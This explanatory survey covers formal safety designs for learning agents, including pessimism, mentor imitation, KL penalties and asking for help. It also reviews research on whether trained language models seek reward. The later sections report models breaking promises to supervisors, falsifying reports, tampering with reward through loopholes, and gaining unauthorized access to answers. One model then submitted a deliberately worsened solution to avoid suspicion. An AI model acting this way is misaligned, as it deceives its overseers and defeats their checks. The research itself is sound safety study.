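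The kind and harsh lever environments from the dogmatic prior example show this. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1 in both. Lever B gives a reward of 1 in the kind environment and ends all reward in the harsh one. The harsh environment is an altered copy of the kind one, where $E$ is the first pull of B. Suppose the kind environment is real and has a weight of 99%. An agent that maximizes expected reward values B at 0.99 and pulls it. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.995$ keeps both environments, so it assigns B a worst-case value of zero and stays with A. If its class did not include the harsh environment, it would pull B at once.

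The dogmatic agent's prior gave the harsh environment 99% of the weight. For the pessimistic agent, 1% is enough, because it takes a minimum instead of an average. It is in effect dogmatic against everything unprecedented. The hypotheses that deter both kinds of agent are available because the model class is closed under alteration. If the pessimistic agent expects the mentor to pull B, it asks the mentor, and one safe pull rules out the harsh environment. If the mentor never pulls B, the agent may stay with A forever.

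Exact maximization matters only when the worst-case value of the agent's best option is close to zero. If that value is less than $\varepsilon$, an agent that accepts a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ might choose a policy with a worst case of zero. The designer can prevent this by making the agent ask the mentor whenever its worst-case value is $\varepsilon$ or less. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm for an approximately optimal version, but it is practical only for very simple classes.

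### Imitating the mentor instead of maximizing reward

A designer who does not need the agent to outperform its mentor can drop the reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines an imitator that keeps a posterior over the demonstrator's possible policies. It considers only policies whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

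For example, suppose two policies remain. One turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and the other turns each way with probability 0.5. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.1. It asks less often as the remaining policies come to agree.

The imitator has a finite bound where the pessimistic agent has only a limit:

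$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty \theta_t^3 \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\Big),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $w(\pi^d)$ is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. The true policy stays among those the imitator takes seriously with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$. The environment never needs to restart, and neither it nor the demonstrator has to follow fixed rules from step to step.

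The bound is extremely loose. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million candidate policies and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$ recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. If these policies start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of cubes to about $2\times10^{50}$. The imitator actually asked about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the chance that the imitator causes something its demonstrator would be unlikely to do. The bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With two actions, $w(\pi^d) = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0005$, the bound stays below 1% over 1,000 steps only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability below about $e^{-15{,}000{,}000}$. The bound is much more useful for events the demonstrator would never cause, because it is then zero, apart from the 5% chance that the true policy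 drops out. Both results require the true policy to be in the class, and the designer needs a rough estimate of its prior weight to choose $\alpha$.

### Keeping a reward maximizer close to an imitator

Another way to use an imitator is to penalize a reward-maximizing agent for straying from what the imitator would do. Developers have often trained language models this way, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the agent strays. The KL divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent, rather than the imitator, chose them.

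*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that limiting an agent's divergence from an ordinary Bayesian imitator of a person can fail to keep the agent close to the person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator assigns a 1% chance to pressing it because it can't rule that out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

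Their main theorem again uses altered copies. For every model of the demonstrator, the class also contains one that behaves identically until some event $E$ and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Once $E$ happens, the agent can follow the high-reward policy at a total cost of at most

$$K(E) + K(U) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \text{ bits}.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest description, $U$ is the utility function, $v$ is the value the policy has to exceed, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the mixture assigned to the history, and $d$ is a constant. If the terms add up to 40, an agent with a lifetime budget of 40 bits can abandon the demonstrator's behaviour completely. This is dangerous if the reward is flawed and the highest scores come from tampering or escaping control.

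More demonstrations help very little, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. This growth claim relies on Kolmogorov complexity, but the main argument requires only that the class include the altered copies. A designer who listed only humanlike policies would avoid the problem, provided the demonstrator was on the list.

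Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. A separate model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which the reward model scored as neutral. The agent used most of its budget early, and staying silent afterwards used little more because Mixtral was likely to continue the pattern. With 10 nats, the agent showed a weaker version of the same behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

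The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviour, but not the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general, because silence was a simple pattern whether or not it earned high reward.

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's distance from a pessimistic imitator, such as one that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any candidate policy. If the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent within a given distance of the imitator is then within the same distance of the demonstrator, and it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If no action keeps the agent within its limit, it has to ask for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to approximate this imitator for large models.

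### Guarantees with a rate

Other researchers have bounded the agent's regret, which is how much reward it loses compared with a reference policy that starts from the same place and then follows its own course. Regret therefore keeps growing if the agent falls into a trap that the reference policy avoids. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, obtains such a bound for an agent with finitely many hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. At intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that is best under it. If any remaining hypothesis gives the mentor no chance of taking the agent's next action, the agent lets the mentor act instead.

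The check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor takes the best action with at least some small probability, which lets the agent approach the performance of the best possible policy even if the mentor is mediocre. The agent discards hypotheses that become too unlikely, so there is a small chance that it discards the true one.

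*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior over worlds. It first proves that having a mentor is not enough to avoid catastrophe in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 sections, and knowing the safe action in one reveals nothing about the others. A wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that has asked about very few sections guesses wrong half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.5}$, or 1 in 270,000, while a mentor who always knew the safe action would face no risk.

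Their positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In this formula $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and $L$ is a constant. The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions but asks the mentor whenever no earlier answer from a nearby situation supports its prediction. It makes few mistakes, and each adds little risk. For example, with $L = 1$ and a supporting answer at a distance of 0.01, a mistake adds at most one percentage point of risk.

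*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states where mistakes can be permanent. If copying the mentor imperfectly changes the agent's probability of ending up in any set of states by at most $\delta$, the agent loses at most about $\delta$ in expected reward per step. The method makes $\delta$ shrink toward zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, so the average loss per step also goes to zero.

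| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation with finitely many hypotheses | Normalized regret of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$; delegations of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ with high probability | Finitely many states and actions; a mentor who avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Asking in unfamiliar situations, catastrophe only | Added risk of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ | Local generalization in $n$ dimensions; a known, learnable class of mentor policies |
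| Asking in unfamiliar states, with rewards | Total regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\log T$; queries of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | The same kind of assumptions, applied to changes of state; fully observed states |

These rates can be slow. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999999 extends the agent's horizon ten-thousandfold but reduces Kosoy's regret bound by a factor of only ten. The bound also grows roughly as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses.

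The familiarity-based method scales worse with the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on queries is about 3% of steps in one dimension and 53% in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound takes $10^{22}$ steps to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could help, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space through queries to the mentor.

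The pessimistic agent avoids an unfamiliar action because it still gives weight to a world in which that action ends all reward. The two familiarity-based proofs don't use such altered copies of the environment. Their agents ask the mentor when the current situation is too far from any the mentor has already answered, so they depend on an accurate measure of distance between situations. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

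## Whether computable and trained learners meet the assumptions

The arguments about tampering, traps and bad priors mostly work without an incomputable step, but they assume a learner that predicts its reward and chooses actions based on that prediction. AIXI does this by definition, as do computable agents modelled on it, which use smaller classes of environments. A trained neural network might not, because training adjusts its behaviour after a reward arrives and doesn't require the network to represent reward.

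### Monte Carlo AIXI and its successors

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues built an AIXI-like agent that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the universal mixture with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict each bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Each leaf corresponds to a context, which is a particular pattern of recent bits. If $k$ of the $n$ bits that followed this context were ones, the leaf gives probability $(k+\frac12)/(n+1)$ that the next bit is a 1.

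There are 677 such trees with a depth of four or less and 458,330 with a depth of five or less, and the agent used depths of up to 96. It can still average over all of them exactly with context-tree weighting, a method from data compression. Let $\mathrm{KT}_c$ be the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed context $c$. The mixture's probability for the same bits is

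$$P_c = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_c + \tfrac12\,P_{0c}\,P_{1c}.$$

The first term treats $c$ as a leaf, and the second conditions on one more past bit. At the maximum depth, only the first term remains. The agent updates one such number at each depth, so the computation per bit grows with the maximum depth rather than the number of trees.

Suppose a 1 has followed a 0 twice and a 0 has followed a 1 twice. Without any context, the counting rule gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. With one bit of context, it gives each pair a probability of 3/8, so all four have a probability of 9/64. The two trees started with equal weight, and the larger one now has six times the weight of the smaller.

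To plan, the agent simulates many possible futures in its learned model, runs more simulations of actions that have turned out well so far, and takes the action with the highest average reward. Veness and colleagues also made it take random actions at a declining rate while it was learning. This protects it from giving up on a good lever too early, as an exact maximizer can.

The agent started without the rules of any game. It reached optimal or nearly optimal play in several small ones, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and three-card Kuhn poker, after between tens of thousands and several million turns. In rock-paper-scissors, its opponent always repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random, a pattern that a shallow suffix tree can capture. In a version of Pac-Man that showed it only its surroundings, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food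 and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The class excludes any environment whose next percept depends on something that has left the context. A suffix tree cannot count lever pulls over a long period, for example, so the class contains no hypothesis in which the lever breaks at the thousandth pull. A tree can, however, represent an action that makes every later reward 0 if that reward never normally occurs, because the latest zero is then enough to predict the next. The class is therefore closed under only some alterations, and the proofs that use altered copies apply to this agent only for triggers that leave a trace in the current context.

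Monte Carlo AIXI meets the main condition, since it predicts its reward and plans to maximize it. But it planned at most about a dozen steps ahead, so it would never spend 50 steps without reward searching for a way to set its reward to 1. It would tamper with its reward only if it came across an opportunity while acting randomly or if one was within a few steps.

Later versions enlarged the model class. Samuel Yang-Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the agent describe its history with features written in formal logic, and applied context-tree weighting to those descriptions instead of the raw bits. Their agent learned to control a simulated epidemic on a large contact network. In 2024 they let a human operator supply new models while the agent is running. This partly addresses realizability, since no amount of data can correct a class that lacks the right model. These agents still maximize reward,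 so a richer class would also help them represent their reward channel.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to Solomonoff's mixture with neural networks. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict each program's output one symbol at a time.

A network trained to minimize average logarithmic loss could make Bayesian forecasts without applying Bayes' rule explicitly. Suppose three quarters of the training sequences are 0000… and the rest are 0101…. After a first 0, the forecast with the lowest average loss gives another 0 a probability of 3/4. After two zeros, it gives a third a probability of 1. A Bayesian with prior weights of 3/4 and 1/4 on the two sequences would make the same forecasts.

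By the same reasoning, the ideal forecast for the output of random programs is Solomonoff's. In practice, the machine has to stop each program after a fixed number of steps, so the training target is a computable mixture that approaches Solomonoff's prior only as the limits grow. The mathematics describes the lowest possible loss but does not prove that a given network can reach it or that training will get the network there.

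In one experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues generated the data from random suffix trees. The best networks came close to context-tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. Larger networks did better on the output of the universal machine, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. This is good evidence that networks can learn a broad range of prediction strategies from the machine's output. However, no one can calculate the optimum for that output, so the results don't show how far the networks remain from Solomonoff's prior.

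### The claim about language models

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff's prior. Their argument turns a trained model into a compressor, which gives short codes to text that the model predicts well. The code and the instructions for decoding it form a program that prints the text $x$. They build the model's weights into the universal machine, so these programs don't have to contain them. Adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the programs for $x$ gives a quantity $\overline M(x)$. Solomonoff's prior on that machine counts the same programs and others besides, so

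$$\overline M(x) \le M(x).$$

This inequality holds for any predictor that can drive a compressor, including Laplace's rule of succession, so it does not set language models apart.

Wan and Mei also state that $\overline M$ approaches $M$ as the model's loss falls. A lower loss shortens the codes and raises $\overline M(x)$, but their argument does not bound the remaining gap. For any fixed model, the gap is unlimited on some sequences. On the sequence that Putnam's rule generates to defeat the model, the probability the model assigns falls to zero, but the probability under Solomonoff's prior does not.

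Their second theorem is that the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) approximates Solomonoff's. The proof replaces a ratio of two values of $M$ with the ratio of the corresponding values of $\overline M$. But lower bounds on two numbers do not determine their ratio. If $M$ gives $x$ probability 0.10 and gives $x$ followed by a 1 probability 0.08, it predicts a 1 with probability 0.8. The values 0.01 and 0.002 are lower bounds on 0.10 and 0.08, but their ratio gives a prediction of 0.2.

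The rest of the case is an analogy. Wan and Mei apply Solomonoff's convergence theorem to language models to explain why they learn from examples in a prompt and why larger models do better. The theorem applies to $M$, and would apply to a language model only if the model approximated $M$ closely enough. They also report that models classified text better after seeing examples on which they had been less confident, with the largest gains for smaller models. This is useful for writing prompts, but many theories of learning would predict that difficult examples are informative.

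Even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would not seek reward, because it lacks the reward maximization that AIXI adds to the universal mixture. If developers give language models anything comparable, they do so through reinforcement learning.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) concerns what this training does. In the simplest method, the network takes an action $a$ after a history $h$, receives a reward $r$, and has its weights $\theta$ changed by

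$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the weights move. The network does not have to receive the reward as an input, predict it, or prefer it to anything else.

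*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that ends up with a rule to grab trash whenever its classifier detects some near the centre of its view. Following the rule earns reward, but the rule doesn't refer to reward, so the robot would have no reason to touch the reward counter even if it were within reach.

Training can also reinforce only what the network actually does. Suppose a cleaning robot tampers with its reward in one episode in a million. Over 10,000 episodes, it has about a 1% chance of tampering even once, so training will probably never reinforce it. AIXI doesn't need to tamper by chance first, because it evaluates plans it has never tried.

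Turner argues only that reward does not automatically become the goal, so it still might in some cases. Cohen's reply about unfamiliar video games gives one reason why it might. Another is that thinking about reward could be a habit that helps in almost every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts because such a goal is reinforced in more situations.

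The kind of reward-seeking also matters. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward in the current episode. Such a system would resemble a boxed myopic agent, but without the box, so it might fake a test result but would have little reason to attempt a slow takeover. A system might also seek reward now to protect some long-term goal, but *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training could erode the extra reasoning this requires if that reasoning never affects the system's behavior.

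### An experiment on successive versions of one model

A model that serves its users behaves like one that serves its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore created conflicts between what users want and what the grader rewards. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

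They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is the behaviour, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where $R$ is how often the copy shows $f$. The other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants, so a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

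The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains several features of this design. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI responds, so the model has no example behavior to imitate. The researchers put the claims in the training data rather than in a prompt because models often recognize a grader preference stated in a prompt as a test. They included a second party because models that had read about only one party's wishes tended to infer that the others agreed.

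The first behaviours concerned programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The other party in each dispute with the grader was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of these three rose from the early to the late versions, while disputes among the three changed much less. The rise was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

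Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty while leadership wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
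|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewards multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make it less honest, but the opposite belief made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

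To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5.

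These results are direct evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's objection, that a trained model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to be rewarded, but they establish less than AIXI's assumption requires. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their test also doesn't distinguish the grader's judgement from the score a computer records, much as the number on the magic box can be confused with the number the camera sees. To distinguish them, the documents would have to describe a case where they differ, such as a bug that gives full marks to answers the grader rejects. A model would exploit the bug if it maximizes the recorded score, but not if it wants to satisfy the grader.

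The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers need not produce the effect.

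### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology to predict which traits spread during training. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by its reward and then rescales. If $s$ is 1 for responses with a trait and 0 for the others, the Price equation for the trait's share $\bar s$ is

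$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, r)}{\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together. For example, let 10% of responses mention the grader and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is $0.1\times0.9\times0.3 = 0.027$ and the average reward is 0.53, so the share rises from 10% to about 15%.

The trait can spread without causing the reward. If careful responses are rewarded and happen to mention the grader more often, the habit of mentioning the grader spreads too. In the paper's simulations, the equation tracked the changes closely, and a trait that no response displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have received. This result expresses Turner's point about exploration mathematically.

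Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework splits the change in a trait into separate training pressures, so researchers can measure which pressure makes an unwanted trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

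If 10,000 training episodes are spread over 10 tasks, a skill that helps in only one task gets about 1,000 chances of reinforcement. If they are spread over 1,000 tasks, it gets about 10. In both cases, working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. When reward-seeking's initial frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

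The prediction concerns general strategies, and seeking reward is only one of them. Others, such as arithmetic and careful reading, also help in many tasks but involve no interest in reward. The count also depends on the model already thinking about the grader sometimes, and on this improving its score. If honest attempts score just as well, the covariance is zero and thinking about the grader gives no advantage.

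Other aspects of training may shape a learner's goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identified salient features as one driver of the agents' behaviour in those environments. An agent that pursues whatever stood out during training may have a goal other than reward.

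### Exploiting a flaw and wanting the reward

Observing a model exploit a flaw in a task is much easier than establishing why it does so. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward and one that let it grade itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain this, because each loophole was part of the game and using it earned reward.

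Højmark and colleagues point out that neither tendency implies the other. A model may learn to skip every difficult test in a programming task without representing a grader, and a model that seeks reward may still do the task as intended whenever that is the surest way to get reward.

Developers have begun to look for the difference inside their models. The report on Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that Anthropic applied to the model's internal activity during reinforcement learning. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model must be aware of its grader to game it on purpose, but awareness doesn't show that it did.

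Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos, describes a clear case of gaming. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It modeled its overseers and planned for how they might react, as Cohen's argument assumes, but a single episode does not show whether it wanted the score itself or only to finish the task without getting caught.

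According to the report on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using what it knew about the grader to earn reward. It may have done this because it valued the reward, or because the grader's likely checks were its best clue to what each task required.
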